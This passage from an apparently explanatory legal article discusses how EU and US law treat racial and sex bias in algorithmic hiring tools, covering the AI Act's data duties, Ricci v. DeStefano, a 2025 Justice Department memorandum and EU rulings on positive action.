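The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the software, has to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider has to deal with the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, as happened in the model of police patrols. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify a measure of fairness.

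Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive and generally forbids companies to process. The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems when the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It comes with conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data, protects it and controls who has access.
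- The provider doesn't pass it to anyone else.
- The provider deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

A retailer that buys its ranking software isn't normally the provider, so this exception wouldn't let it collect race data for its own audit. Sex and age aren't in the sensitive category, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

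The Act's outright bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data such as a face, so a company can't run applicants' photographs through software that guesses their race. The duties for high-risk hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 under the original text. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, and letting more companies process sensitive data to find bias. A company would need to check the amended text before relying on either the 2026 date or the narrow exception.

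### Using race to correct a ranking

The retailer might try to fix its ratio before anyone sues, most simply by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants. But the 1991 law forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race on employment-related tests, and a formula that scores job applicants looks a lot like such a test. A racial quota in the finished list would face much the same objection.

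Throwing out the results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

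That distinction helps a company that tests several formulas before using any and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. Every applicant then faces the same formula and cut-off. Pope and Sydnor's method has a similar advantage, because it uses race to fit the formula but not to score applicants. Courts have said little about either method, and a challenger could still object that race influenced the choice of formula.

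The Justice Department's memorandum of July 2025 makes this objection more serious. The memorandum, which is guidance for organisations that receive federal money, treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an organisation adopts them to help or harm a group. Its examples include recruiting from particular places or institutions because of their racial make-up, and asking applicants about "lived experience" to learn their race indirectly. It doesn't mention choosing between two equally accurate formulas, but a company that picks one because it selects more Black applicants has chosen a neutral criterion partly for its racial effect. A company that refuses to make that choice can be held liable at the last step of a disparate-impact case.

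Scholars who defend the memorandum start from the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, in which the Court warned that institutions can't do indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. They add that interviews are limited, so every interview slot that a new formula gives to a Black applicant comes from someone else. They argue that *Feeney* should apply in the same way whichever group the decision maker wants to help.

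The argument against the memorandum is that *Feeney* concerned rules adopted because of their *adverse* effect on a group, and an employer that wants to stop excluding Black applicants doesn't necessarily want to exclude white ones. Justice Kennedy wrote in 2007 that officials could consider the racial make-up of neighbourhoods when choosing where to build schools. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's policy of reserving places for the top pupils at each middle school, although the policy had reduced the share of offers going to Asian Americans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting. Hellman's conclusion about preferences for first-generation students also conflicts with the memorandum.

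The objection to the memorandum seems strongest when a company removes an input it can't justify anyway. If distance from home adds nothing to the retailer's predictions, dropping it removes an arbitrary disadvantage. The objection is weaker when a company adds an irrelevant input just to change the racial mix.

Openly race-conscious plans have also become riskier. In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines, which allowed employers to take voluntary affirmative action after their own analysis found an actual or potential adverse impact. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions permitting some voluntary plans still stand.

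EU law gives employers somewhat more room. The Court of Justice has allowed public employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, provided they also consider each candidate's individual circumstances. It has rejected a rule that preferred a less qualified candidate. Whether an employer can apply such a preference to a ranking therefore depends largely on which scores count as equal. Applicants who score 0.74 and 0.73 are equally qualified for any practical purpose, but an employer that treats the ranking as exact would have to consider the first better qualified.
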